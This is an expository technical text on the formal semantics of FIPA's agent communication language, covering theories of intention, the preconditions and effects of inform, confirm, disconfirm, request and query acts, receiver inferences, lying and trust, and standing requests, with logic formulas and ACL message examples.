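|---|---|
| `Uᵢ` | Agent i thinks it likely that |
| `Bⱼ` | agent j believes that |
| `Iⱼ` | agent j intends that |
| `Done(a, …)` | action a take place, and that just before it |
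| `Bᵢp` | agent i believe p |

If a is a delivery and p is "the road is open", then i thinks j probably believes that j intends the delivery to happen once i believes the road is open.

FIPA's own translation instead attributes the intention to i, which would require `Iᵢ` in place of `Iⱼ`. The mistake is probably in the formula. An agent intends something exactly when it believes that it does, so `Bⱼ` is redundant before `Iⱼ` but not before `Iᵢ`, because j can be wrong about what i intends.

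### Two theories of intention

In the abstract of *Intention is choice with commitment*, the 1990 paper behind FIPA's account of intention, Cohen and Levesque describe their aim as making explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. They were formalising the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions, unlike desires, are stable and guide further planning. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, state Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal. In FIPA's letters, it is:

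```
PGᵢφ  ≡  Cᵢ(Later φ) ∧ Bᵢ¬φ ∧
         ((Bᵢφ ∨ Bᵢ(Never φ)) Before ¬Cᵢ(Later φ))
```

The agent chooses that φ come true later and believes that φ is false now. Before it stops choosing φ, it must come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Cohen and Levesque then define an intention to perform an action as a persistent goal in which the agent is committed to having performed the action immediately after believing it was about to do so. This excludes accidents, so a courier that intends to deliver box 17 but hands it over believing it is box 18 has not carried out its intention.

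In their theory, an agent that intends a proposition to become true must itself do something that brings it about. Herzig and Lorini credit Sadek, who published a study of intention in 1992, with the objection that this requirement is too strong, because agent i may ask agent j to act instead. Sadek's logic still builds intention out of choice and belief, but it allows i to intend a result that another agent will produce. A communication language needs this change. Otherwise, an agent that cannot deliver a box itself could not intend the delivery, and would have no intention from which to plan a request.

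Herzig and Longin (2004), in *C&L intention revisited*, argue that Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention and a variant by Sadek and Bretier are both too strong, and propose a weaker one. *A logic of intention with cooperation principles* treats intention as a basic operator that does not depend on choice. Herzig and Lorini add that Cohen and Levesque's definition is too weak in one respect. It does not require the agent's action to cause the result, so an agent that wants sunshine and eats breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sunshine.

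### Objections to the theory

*Modeling Rational Agents* describes an agent as fanatically committed if it gives up a goal only when it believes the goal achieved or unachievable. FIPA's annex mentions no other grounds, which is a problem when circumstances change. Suppose i has asked j to deliver a box and the customer then withdraws the order. The delivery has not happened and is still possible, so i must go on intending it. Yet the library includes the act `cancel` so that an agent can announce that it has dropped such an intention. Herzig and Lorini repair the definition by also letting an agent drop a goal once it has achieved the larger goal behind it. To handle the withdrawn order, this condition would also have to cover larger goals that the agent has abandoned.

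KQML's developers raised the opposite case in their February 1997 comments on FIPA's draft. They asked what prevents a very pessimistic agent from routinely dropping its goals because it does not believe it can achieve them. The 2002 annex does not rule this out. KD45 requires beliefs to be consistent but not to be supported by evidence, so the pessimistic agent complies with the definition. The same commentators imagined an agent with little memory that discards its most recent goals whenever its list is full. This agent violates the definition, although another agent might see no difference between the two.

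In 1992 Munindar Singh raised three problems with Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel and colleagues restate and try to solve. The first is that agents can succeed without doing anything. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose an agent has the persistent goal of winning a lottery and never comes to believe that winning is impossible. Suppose also that it is never wrong when it believes it has won. It must eventually drop the goal, and the only permitted reason left is that it believes it has won. Since that belief is never wrong, the agent wins whether or not it has bought a ticket. Creel and colleagues respond by assuming that agents do not procrastinate forever, so a committed agent eventually forms a plan it considers certain to work. The win then results from an action, but the new assumption guarantees a plan even where no good one exists.

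Singh's second problem is that an agent cannot intentionally perform the same action twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe the goal is not yet true, but an agent that has just rung an alarm believes it has just rung it. FIPA's notation has the same problem, because `Iᵢ Done(a)` implies `¬Bᵢ Done(a)`. Creel and colleagues solve it by attaching an expected outcome to each intention. The second ring is meant to warn the people within earshot then, who may not be the people who heard the first. The repair is convincing, though it makes the formulas longer.

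The third problem is that, in the original theory, an agent that intends to carry out two plans has to know in advance how it will interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which requires only a commitment, from a strong one, which requires a complete plan for the present moment. FIPA's annex cites Cohen and Levesque but not Singh. Its single operator I does not distinguish weak from strong intentions.

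In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh also insists that a theory of commitment must suit agents with limited reasoning ability. Possible-worlds semantics makes it hard to model such agents' beliefs too. A logical truth holds in every world, so every agent believes all logical truths, and by axiom K it also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience, and Creel and colleagues admit that their revised theory still has it.

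Logical omniscience affects even simple messages. To ask a yes-or-no question with `query-if`, an agent must have no belief or leaning about the answer. Suppose i wants to ask a calculating agent whether 8,051 is a prime number. The answer follows from the rules of arithmetic (8,051 is 83 times 97), so if i believes those rules, it already believes the answer and is not allowed to ask. FIPA says that i "(implicitly)" believes p, which covers consequences the agent has never worked out, but the precondition of `query-if` uses that same implicit belief. An implementer who wants agents to delegate calculations has to read `Bᵢ` as what the program has stored or derived, and such a program need not satisfy axiom K.

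## Telling another agent something, and what the receiver may conclude

Suppose agent i believes that it is raining and wants the courier j to believe it too. FIPA's library has three primitive acts that i could use. All three require i to be sincere, but they differ in what i must already believe about j's view of the weather.

```
<i, inform (j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
  RE: Bⱼφ

<i, confirm (j, φ)>
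  FP: Bᵢφ ∧ BᵢUⱼφ
  RE: Bⱼφ

<i, disconfirm (j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢ¬φ ∧ Bᵢ(Uⱼφ ∨ Bⱼφ)
  RE: Bⱼ¬φ
```

Agent i may use `inform` if, as far as it knows, j has no view of φ. According to FIPA, an agent uses `confirm` when it believes that the receiver already thinks the proposition likely. It uses `disconfirm` when it believes that the proposition is false and that the receiver accepts it or thinks it likely. In FIPA's prose definitions, the sender also intends the receiver to share its view. The FP lines omit this intention because, under a general rule, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends the act's rational effect.

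The content of a `disconfirm` is the error, not the correction. In the library's example, agent i sets j right about sharks by disconfirming `(mammal shark)`. To tell a courier who expects a dry day that it is raining, i therefore has to disconfirm that it is not raining:

```
(disconfirm
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology weather-reports
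  :content  "((not (raining today)))")
```

If the developer forgets the `not`, i tells j that the day is dry.

### Choosing among the three acts

The table below applies the formulas to a sender i that believes r, "it is raining". Each row gives i's most specific belief about j's view.

| What i believes about j | Formula | Act open to i |
|---|---|---|
| j believes it is raining | `BᵢBⱼr` | None |
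| j thinks rain likely | `BᵢUⱼr` | `confirm` r |
| j has no view | `Bᵢ¬(Bifⱼr ∨ Uifⱼr)` | `inform` r |
| j thinks dry weather likely | `BᵢUⱼ¬r` | `disconfirm` ¬r |
| j believes it is dry | `BᵢBⱼ¬r` | `disconfirm` ¬r |
| j believes it is dry or thinks so, i cannot tell which | `Bᵢ(Uⱼ¬r ∨ Bⱼ¬r)` | `disconfirm` ¬r |
| Nothing: j may or may not have a view | `¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼr ∨ Uifⱼr)` | `inform` r |
| j believes it is raining or thinks so, i cannot tell which | `Bᵢ(Uⱼr ∨ Bⱼr)` | None |
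| j has some view, i cannot tell which way | `Bᵢ(Bifⱼr ∨ Uifⱼr)` | None |

At most one act is available in each row. If i believes that j thinks rain likely, it also believes that j has a view on the matter, so the precondition of `inform` fails. The same reasoning separates `inform` from `disconfirm`. To confirm r and disconfirm ¬r at once, i would have to believe that j leans both towards rain and away from it, which a consistent agent cannot believe. FIPA states that it designed the preconditions of `inform` to keep the acts apart when several of them could have the same effect.

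The acts do not cover every case, however. Suppose i knows that j gets reports from a weather service, but i has not seen today's report. Because i believes that j has a view on whether it is raining, i may not use `inform`. Because i has no belief about which way j leans, i may not use `confirm` or `disconfirm` either. Yet j may well not believe that it is raining. This situation must be common, since an agent with a sensor or a database can be expected to have views on whatever that source covers. A sender with no idea about the receiver's views may use `inform`, but a sender that knows a little more may be unable to use any of the three acts.

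The row above it shows a smaller gap of the same kind. `disconfirm` applies whether the receiver firmly believes something or only leans towards it, while `confirm` applies only to a leaning. A sender that cannot tell whether j is sure of the rain or merely expects it therefore has no act it can use to tell j that it is raining.

Agent i can get round both gaps within the standard by informing j of its own belief, with the content `((B (agent-identifier :name i) (raining today)))`. The precondition then concerns what j thinks about i's beliefs, and i will often know nothing about that. The content language must have an operator for belief, so SL0 and SL1 are not enough. An agent that only thinks rain likely may not inform j that it is raining, but it may inform j that it thinks rain likely, using `U` in place of `B`. A forecasting agent would have to phrase most of its messages this way.

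*Speech acts as announcements* (Guiraud, Herzig and Lorini, 2009) defines these acts differently. It starts from a basic act, assert, which can be used whatever the hearer believes. Its version of inform requires the speaker to believe that the hearer has no opinion, which is more than FIPA requires. Its version of confirm applies when the speaker believes that the hearer already believes the content. This is closer to what a hotel does when it confirms a booking, but FIPA allows nothing in that case, which is the first row of the table.

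### What the preconditions take from Grice

FIPA relates the conditions about the receiver to Grice's maxims of quantity and relation. An agent gives too much information if it tells the receiver something the receiver already believes, and FIPA calls a `confirm` irrelevant if the sender believes that the receiver is not in doubt.

Rationality alone justifies only part of this. Agent i cannot intend j to believe there is rain if i thinks j already believes it, which explains the first row of the table. It would not be irrational for i to use `inform` on a courier that expected a dry day, but FIPA forbids this, only to reserve that case for `disconfirm`.

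The formulas also capture only one side of each maxim. They stop a sender from repeating what the receiver knows, but they do not require it to say enough, or to say anything the receiver could use. Agent i would comply fully if it informed the courier of the height of Mont Blanc. Relevance depends on the conversation, which the precondition of `inform` does not refer to. *Motivational Attitudes and Norms in a unified Agent Communication Language* (Agerri, 2006) argues for changing which conditions belong in the definitions of the acts and which belong in context-sensitive norms of conversation. Relevance conditions seem to be good candidates for the norms.

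### The infinite version of inform

The annex to the library prints a second precondition for `inform`, which FIPA describes as the complete theoretical version. The shorter one is the "operationalised" version. Written out, and without the conditions that merely repeat an earlier one, the complete version begins like this:

```
FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼφ
    ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼ¬Bᵢφ ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼBᵢBⱼ¬Bᵢφ ∧ …
    ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼBᵢBⱼφ ∧ ¬BᵢBⱼBᵢBⱼBᵢBⱼφ ∧ …
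```

The second line starts with the condition that i does not believe that j believes that i does not believe φ, so i does not expect j to take the message for a lie. The third line starts with the condition that i does not believe that j believes that i believes that j already believes φ. This means i does not expect j to find the message pointless. Each later condition adds another level of belief about the other agent's beliefs, and both lines continue without end.

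No program can check an infinite list of conditions one by one, but every condition after the first only requires the agent not to believe something. In practice, an agent meets nearly all of them automatically if it stores few beliefs about beliefs and treats anything it has not stored or derived as not believed.

Although FIPA includes this version "for completeness only", it differs in substance from the short one. It does not mention uncertainty, and the only view of φ that it forbids i to attribute to j is outright belief. So i could inform a courier that expects a dry day, or one that has some view i cannot identify. This would close both gaps in the table, but `inform` would overlap with `confirm` and `disconfirm`. Implementers should follow the short version, because it is the one in the body of the library and the only one under which the acts exclude one another.

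### What a message entitles the receiver to believe

So far only the sender has had anything to check. Two properties in the annex describe what an agent may infer when it observes a communicative act. With i as the sender and j as the receiver (the annex has the letters the other way round), they are:

```
Property 4:  Bⱼ(Done(a) ∧ Agent(i, a) ⇒ Iᵢ RE(a))
Property 5:  Bⱼ(Done(a) ⇒ FP(a))
```

By Property 4, j believes that whoever performs an act intends its rational effect. FIPA calls this the intentional effect. If i has informed j that it is raining, j concludes that i intends j to believe it. FIPA adds a stricter formula in which i intends j to recognise this intention. Guiraud and colleagues find the same idea in Grice, who held that a speaker who communicates wants the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to achieve.

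By Property 5, j believes that the act's lasting preconditions hold. The most useful of these is sincerity, which lets j conclude that i believes it is raining. FIPA applies the property to all preconditions that do not refer to time. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it covers `BᵢUⱼφ`, which is part of the precondition of `confirm`. After the confirmation, the receiver would conclude that i still thinks j is uncertain about φ, as though i expected its message to fail. The library's prose avoids this problem by listing only two conclusions for each of the three acts: the receiver may believe that the sender holds the view it expressed, and that the sender wants the receiver to share it. A developer does better to implement these two conclusions than the formula.

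According to FIPA, whether j comes to believe that it is raining depends on j's trust in i's sincerity and reliability. Trusting i's sincerity lets j infer from the message that i believes it is raining (`Bᵢr`), and trusting i's reliability lets j infer from that belief that it is raining (`r`). If j believes both `Bᵢr` and `Bᵢr ⇒ r`, then by axiom K it believes `r`. FIPA supplies the first premise through Property 5 but leaves the second to each agent's designer.

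The next table follows a single `inform` through both agents, starting from a j that has no view of the weather.

| Moment | Agent i | Agent j |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | `Bᵢr`, `IᵢBⱼr`, no belief about j's view | No attitude to r |
| j has received it | `Bᵢr`, `IᵢBⱼr` | `BⱼIᵢBⱼr`, `BⱼBᵢr`, no attitude to r |
| j trusts i on the weather | `Bᵢr`, `IᵢBⱼr` | The same, and `Bⱼr` |
| i learns that j believes it | `Bᵢr`, `BᵢBⱼr`, intention dropped | The same |

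Agent i's state does not change between the first row and the third. It knows that it has sent a message, but the network may have lost it, or j may have received it and remained unconvinced. The intention therefore persists, the preconditions still hold, and i may send the same `inform` again. None of the 22 acts is an acknowledgement. j cannot repeat the news to i, because j now believes that i believes it is raining, and repeating it would violate the precondition of `inform`. j can instead inform i that j believes it, with the content `((B (agent-identifier :name j) (raining today)))`. By Property 5, i then concludes that j believes it is raining, so i's intention has been met.

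### When the sender is lying

Because of the sincerity condition, no agent can properly inform another of a sentence of the form "It is raining, but I do not believe it", which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Guiraud and colleagues prove that only an agent with inconsistent beliefs can believe such a sentence about itself, and FIPA's logic excludes inconsistent beliefs.

An ordinary lie is harder to deal with. Suppose i believes that the day is dry but sends j an `inform` that it is raining. The precondition `Bᵢr` is false, so i has not performed a proper `inform`, but its message is identical to an honest one.

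If j does not suspect a lie, it concludes that i believes it is raining. This belief is false, but it causes no problem in the logic. A problem arises if j can read i's rain gauge and believes that i does not believe it is raining. By Property 5, i would believe it is raining if it had performed an `inform`. So j must conclude that i has not performed one, even though j has received the message. Without an `inform`, j cannot use Property 4 to infer that i wants j to believe it is raining, which is the most valuable thing to learn from a detected lie.

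A receiver that only suspects a lie is in a similar position, because doubting i's honesty means doubting that an `inform` took place at all. The library's prose is more sensible here than its formulas. An agent "entitled" to believe something may still decline to, and FIPA would hardly mention trust in the sender's sincerity if it were guaranteed. Property 5 is best treated as a presumption that contrary evidence can defeat, although the annex presents it as a law of the logic.

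The FIPA standard leaves the problem of insincerity out of scope, and its example of a reason for insincerity, protecting confidential information, understates that problem. An agent can often protect a secret by declining to answer. The problem is harder when the sender gains by being believed, as a seller does when it tells a buyer that it has another offer.

Researchers who want to model such agents have to change the definition. Guiraud and colleagues treat an assertion as a public announcement of a goal. When i asserts r to j, every agent discards the worlds in which i does not have the goal that j believe r, and keeps its own goals. The hearer learns what the speaker wants whether or not it considers the speaker honest, and a designer can add sincerity as an extra condition. This definition handles a detected lie well but has trouble with surprises. If j had been certain that i had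 no such goal, the announcement would eliminate every world j considers possible, and j would end up believing everything. The logic has no axiom D to rule this out, and Guiraud and colleagues leave belief revision to later work.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) keeps FIPA's `inform` as a message type but turns its sincerity condition into a test that an utterance can pass or fail. It adds a second test, whether the content is true, which gives four kinds of utterance. The example comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which the prisoner Pablo is interrogated about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. In the paper's stylised version, he first names Madrid, which is both a lie and false. He then names the cemetery, also meaning to lie, but Ramon happens to be there, and the interrogators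 find and kill him. FIPA's definition excludes both lies, even the one that gave the interrogators a true belief, but accepts an honest mistake.

Their program treats a speaker who does not believe a statement as believing it to be false, so it cannot represent a speaker who has no view on what they are saying. FIPA's logic can, because "no attitude" is one of its five positions, but the precondition of `inform` rules out that speaker's assertions as well as a liar's.

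In *Grounding and the expression of belief*, Gaudou, Herzig and Longin focus on what a speaker has expressed rather than what it believes. A speaker that asserts r publicly expresses the belief that r, and the hearers can together establish that it has done so, even if it is lying.

### From hearing to believing

A receiver still needs a rule for when to believe what it is told. Two papers on the dialogue system ViewGen keep this rule out of the definition of the act. In *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, an inform has preconditions but no effect. The hearer ascribes each precondition to the speaker, much as in Property 5, and the act succeeds once the hearer understands the speaker's state of mind. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* adds a separate step in which the hearer accepts the belief if it has no evidence to the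 contrary and considers the speaker a reliable source, such as an expert on the subject.

The first of these conditions resembles an older proposal by Raymond Perrault, in which a hearer believes what it is told unless this conflicts with what it already believes. Old beliefs persist in Perrault's theory, so a courier convinced that the day is dry would stay convinced whatever it was told. A `disconfirm` could therefore never overturn a firm belief, which is one of the two uses FIPA designed it for.

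In *Belief reconstruction in cooperative dialogues*, Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and colleagues (1998) review Sadek's criticisms of Perrault, find shortcomings in Sadek's own approach, and propose organising belief change by topic. They attach a set of topics to every agent, speech act and formula. An agent's topics are those it is competent to speak about, and an act's topics determine which of the hearer's beliefs it can affect. Herzig and Longin (2000) took up the same problem in *Belief Dynamics in Cooperative Dialogues*.

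Suppose the warehouse agent i is competent on the subject of boxes but not of roads. If i tells j that box 17 weighs 40 kilograms, j adopts the belief. Agent j must also reconsider whether its bicycle can carry the box, which depends on the weight, but it keeps its belief about the customer's address. If i tells j that the road is closed, j learns only that i thinks so. The method gives j the missing premise `Bᵢφ ⇒ φ` only for subjects on which i is competent, which is a reasonable picture of how people treat experts. It is also very strict. A competent agent's beliefs on its own topics are always true, so the method cannot represent a warehouse agent that gets a box's weight wrong because of a faulty scale.

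Icard and colleagues also model acceptance separately from the utterance. Pablo's interrogators search a place only if the program lists his statement about it as credible to them. In the original scenario, they would not find a statement about Madrid credible. When the researchers list it as credible and change nothing else, the interrogators leave for Madrid and Pablo gains time to escape. The outcome depends on the hearers' trust, but the program does not explain where that trust comes from. A programmer lists which statements the hearers find credible, without reference to how often the speaker has been right before.

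More recent work treats acceptance less as all-or-nothing. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) models the resistance that new information meets when it does not fit a participant's existing beliefs. In dialogues from a collaborative task, the model predicted how participants updated their beliefs.

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes two practical ways to program a receiving agent in the language AgentSpeak. In the first, the programmer supplies a function that the agent consults when a message arrives. The function can encode whom the agent trusts for information and who has the authority to give it orders. In the second, the agent records the source of each belief and decides whether to rely on it only when it is about to act. A courier could then pack a waterproof cover on i's report of rain alone, but require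 a second source before it cancels the day's deliveries. If it later discovers that i lied, it can also find every belief that came from i.

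## Requesting an action and asking a question

With `inform`, `confirm` and `disconfirm`, agent i tries to change what agent j believes. To get a box delivered, it needs `request`, the fourth primitive act:

```
<i, request (j, a)>
  FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)
  RE: Done(a)
```

The rational effect is that action a has taken place. The first precondition consists of the preconditions of a that concern i's own attitudes. A delivery may have none, because it depends on the box and the road rather than on what i thinks. The other two preconditions are that i believes j is the agent that performs a, and that i does not believe j already intends to do so.

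The formula does not require i to believe that j can make the delivery. Sadek and colleagues explain in their proposal that i has to consider the action performable only as far as i itself is concerned. Agent i may therefore ask for a delivery without checking whether j has a van.

### Two versions of the last condition

The body of FIPA's library and its annex disagree about the last condition.

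| Place | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Library entry | `¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)` | Agent i does not believe that j intends to do a |
| Annex | `Bᵢ ¬PGⱼ Done(a)` | Agent i believes that j does not have a as a persistent goal |

The annex's condition is stronger, because any agent that meets it also meets the library's. In the annex, an intention is a persistent goal with a further requirement, so an agent without the persistent goal also lacks the intention. If i believes that j does not have the persistent goal, then by axiom K it believes that j does not have the intention, and by axiom D it cannot also believe that j has it. The reverse does not hold, because an agent that knows nothing about j's plans meets the library's condition but not the annex's.

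The difference matters when a message may have gone missing. Suppose i has asked for a delivery and heard nothing. The network may have lost the request, or j may have received it and already be planning the route. Because i can no longer be sure that j lacks the goal, it may not ask again under the annex's condition, though it may under the library entry. UMBC (1997), the Maryland university where much of the KQML work was done, called the annex's condition counterintuitive in its comments on FIPA's first draft and asked how an agent would ever establish that another lacks the goal.

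The annex's formula comes from the French proposal. A superseded FIPA text of 2000 already has the weaker condition, so FIPA apparently changed the library entry but not the annex. Implementers should follow the library entry, which is practical between agents that don't know each other. Neither version allows a reminder, because i may not repeat the request once it believes that j intends to make the delivery.

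### Acts that an agent can plan but not send

Suppose i wants to know whether road 7 is open. It would like j to say that the road is open if j believes that, and that it is not open if j believes that instead. FIPA combines these two possible messages in `inform-if`. With i as the agent that gives the information, the definition is:

```
<i, inform-if (j, φ)>  ≡  <i, inform (j, φ)> | <i, inform (j, ¬φ)>
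  FP: Bifᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
  RE: Bifⱼφ
```

The preconditions and effect follow from a general rule in the annex. An agent may plan a choice between several acts if the preconditions of at least one hold, and the effect of the choice is that at least one of the acts' effects comes about. Here i must believe φ or believe its negation (`Bifᵢφ`), and j will come to believe one or the other (`Bifⱼφ`). The condition about j's existing views is the same for both messages, because `Bif` and `Uif` treat a proposition and its negation alike.

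`inform-if` is a macro act, so an agent can plan it or ask another agent to perform it, but cannot send it. The agent performing it sends one of the two `inform` messages. If `inform-if` were sent as a performative, the message's content would be "road 7 is open" whether the road was open or closed, and the receiver would learn only that the sender believed one or the other.

Macro acts are useful because an agent can plan one before it knows the answer. Agent j can plan to tell i whether the road is open, go and look, and then send whichever `inform` is true.

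`inform-ref` does the same for questions that ask who, what or how much:

```
<i, inform-ref (j, ιx δ(x))>  ≡
    <i, inform (j, ιx δ(x) = r₁)> | … | <i, inform (j, ιx δ(x) = rₖ)>
  FP: Brefᵢ ιx δ(x) ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Brefⱼ ιx δ(x) ∨ Urefⱼ ιx δ(x))
  RE: Brefⱼ ιx δ(x)
```

SL's `any` and `all` can replace ι. In FIPA's example, an agent plans to tell another the current time and then informs it that the time is 10:45. The list of possible messages may be infinite even when there are few possible objects, because each object has endless descriptions. Paris, for example, is also the capital of France and the city with the Eiffel Tower. An answer has to use an expression that identifies the object, such as a standard name. "The price of plums is the price of plums" is true, but it doesn't tell the receiver what the price is.

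### Questions as requests

To ask a yes-or-no question, i requests an `inform-if` from j. FIPA abbreviates this request as `query-if`:

```
<i, query-if (j, φ)>  ≡  <i, request (j, a)>
  where a = <j, inform-if (i, φ)>
  FP: ¬Bifᵢφ ∧ ¬Uifᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)
  RE: Done(<j, inform (i, φ)> | <j, inform (i, ¬φ)>)
```

An agent can therefore send the same question in a short form or a long one. This is the short form:

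```
(query-if
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology roads
  :content  "((open road7))")
```

The long form spells out the action that i wants from j:

```
(request
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology roads
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name j)
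        (inform-if
          :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name i))
          :sender   (agent-identifier :name j)
          :language fipa-sl
          :ontology roads
          :content  \"((open road7))\")))")
```

The formula requires i to have neither a belief nor a leaning about φ. This condition is the part of the preconditions of `inform-if` that concerns i's attitudes. Agent j may tell i whether φ is true only if j does not believe that i already has a view. Since this precondition is about what j believes, FIPA uses a "double-mirror transformation" to convert it into a condition on i. The annex refers readers to two of Sadek's 1991 publications for the transformation. The resulting condition is reasonable, since an agent has no need to ask for what it already knows.

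The condition also makes the answer possible. When j receives the question, it may conclude by Property 5 that i has no view of φ. Agent j therefore does not believe that i has one, which is a precondition for replying with an `inform`.

`query-ref` is the corresponding request for an `inform-ref`. The rational effect in its library entry mistakenly shows the same agent asking and answering the question. The annex shows the two roles correctly.

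A request can also offer a longer list of possible answers. In FIPA's example, the sender asks whether a traveller wants first class, business class or economy class, which is a request for one of three `inform` acts. The library has no separate performative for such a question, so the sender has to write out the full `request`.

### When the sender already has an idea of the answer

If i thinks road 7 is probably open, `Uᵢφ` holds and i cannot use `query-if`. This is true even if i puts the chance at only 51%, so a program that assigns a probability to everything could hardly ever ask a yes-or-no question.

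The annex has a different question for this case, in which i requests that j either confirm or disconfirm the proposition. Its precondition is that i leans towards φ, and an agent that leans the other way can ask about ¬φ. From the question, j learns which way i leans, so it can satisfy the precondition of `confirm` or `disconfirm` when it answers. This question has no performative of its own among the 22 acts. The sender has to use `request` with a choice of actions as its content, shortened here:

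```
(| (action j (confirm    … :content \"((open road7))\"))
   (action j (disconfirm … :content \"((open road7))\")))
```

`query-ref` has a similar restriction: i may not ask for the price of plums if it thinks some value is likely. If i suspects that the price is 8, it can ask j to confirm or disconfirm that. If j disconfirms it and i has no other guess, i may then ask for the price with `query-ref`. Most developers will find this too laborious and will use `query-if` and `query-ref` whenever their agent is unsure. This breaks the formal definition but is unlikely to cause problems if the receiver just looks up the answer.

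An examiner's question is a clearer violation. The examiner already believes the answer, so `¬Bifᵢφ` is false, and a candidate who applied Property 5 would wrongly conclude that the examiner did not know it. The same applies to a server that asks for a password it has on file. Searle had treated exam questions as a separate kind, in which the speaker wants to know whether the hearer knows the answer.

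The examiner can stay within the standard by asking about the candidate's belief. To test whether j knows that 8,051 is not prime, i sends a `query-if` with this content:

```
((B (agent-identifier :name j) (not (prime 8051))))
```

Agent i has a belief about the number but no belief about what j believes about it, so the preconditions hold. In FIPA's English description of `query-if`, the sender asks the receiver whether "(it believes that)" a proposition is true, which blurs the distinction between the proposition and the receiver's belief about it. In the formula, the question is only about the proposition.

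### From the wish to know to the message

An agent that reasons with these definitions can work out for itself that it should ask a question. The annex gives three properties that connect intentions to acts:

```
Property 1:  Iᵢp ⇒ Iᵢ Done(a₁ | … | aₙ)
Property 2:  Iᵢ Done(a) ⇒ Bᵢ Feasible(a) ∨ Iᵢ Bᵢ Feasible(a)
Property 3:  Iᵢ Done(a) ⇒ Iᵢ RE(a)
```

By Property 1, an agent that intends p also intends that someone perform one of the acts whose rational effect is p. This covers only acts the agent knows and has no reason to avoid. By Property 2, an agent that intends an act either believes the act is feasible or intends to come to believe it is. By Property 3, an agent that intends a communicative act also intends its rational effect.

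FIPA applies the first two properties to the question "Has the flight from Paris arrived?" Let φ be the proposition that the flight has arrived.

| Step | Agent i's state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `IᵢBifᵢφ`: it intends to know whether the flight has arrived | Given |
| 2 | `BᵢBifⱼφ`: it believes that j knows | Given |
| 3 | `Iᵢ Done(<j, inform-if (i, φ)>)`: it intends that j tell it | Property 1, because this act would have the effect in step 1 |
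| 4 | It believes that j is in a position to tell it | Property 2 requires this check, and step 2 supplies part of the answer |
| 5 | `Iᵢ Done(<i, query-if (j, φ)>)`: it intends to ask j | Property 1, because a question has the effect in step 3 |
| 6 | It believes that it is in a position to ask | Property 2 requires this check, and i knows its own state of mind |
| 7 | It sends the question | No further intention follows |

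The annex states that i's initial attitudes are enough for the checks in steps 4 and 6, but the two it lists are not. In step 4, i must also believe that j does not think i already has a view. In step 6, i must have no leaning about the flight. It does follow from step 1 that i has no firm belief, because an agent cannot intend what it believes to be so already. But an agent that thinks the flight has probably landed may still intend to find out. FIPA includes both missing conditions in its summary of the plan:

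```
<i, ynquestion (j, φ)>
  FP: BᵢBifⱼφ ∧ ¬Bifᵢφ ∧ ¬Uifᵢφ ∧ Bᵢ¬Bⱼ(Bifᵢφ ∨ Uifᵢφ)
  RE: Bifᵢφ
```

The summary omits the condition that j is not already planning to answer. Under the library's version of `request`, i meets this condition by having no belief about j's plans. The annex's version would require i to have a further belief, which is missing from the annex's example. This is another reason to prefer the library's version.

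`ynquestion` describes a whole plan and is not one of the 22 acts. Its effect is that i knows the answer, whereas the effect of `query-if` is only that j gives one. The plan also requires i to believe that j knows whether the flight has arrived. The formula for `query-if` lacks this condition, so a developer who programs only that formula will build an agent that asks others questions even when it knows they don't have the answer.

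If i is unsure whether j knows, the second half of Property 2 applies, and i intends to find out whether j does. For example, i might first ask whether j has access to the arrivals board. To learn the same thing, i may therefore send one message or several, depending on what it believes at the start.

Property 3 gives the same chain of intentions in reverse. If i intends to ask the question, it intends that j answer, and if it intends that j answer, it intends to know whether the flight has arrived. This rules out some ordinary uses of questions, such as asking j about the flight only to check that j is still running. A program that does this intends to get a reply but not to learn whether the flight has arrived, so it violates Property 3.

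### Standing requests

Sometimes i wants j to act later, when something happens. With `request-when`, i asks j to act the first time a condition becomes true, such as by sending a notification as soon as an alarm occurs. With `request-whenever`, i asks j to act each time the condition becomes true again after having been false. With `subscribe`, i asks j for the current value of something and its new value whenever it changes.

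In the library's example of `request-whenever`, i wants to know the price of widgets each time it rises above 50:

```
(request-whenever
  :sender   (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name j))
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology widget-market
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name j)
        (inform-ref
          :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name i))
          :sender   (agent-identifier :name j)
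          :language fipa-sl
          :ontology widget-market
          :content  \"((iota ?x (= (price widget) ?x)))\"))
      (> (price widget) 50))")
```

The next table shows what j would report under each act if it checked the price every hour. The two conditional requests use the condition that the price is above 50, and the subscription is to the price itself.

| Time | Price | `request-when` | `request-whenever` | `subscribe` |
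|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 48 | – | – | 48 |
| 10:00 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 11:00 | 55 | – | – | 55 |
| 12:00 | 49 | – | – | 49 |
| 13:00 | 51 | – | 51 | 51 |

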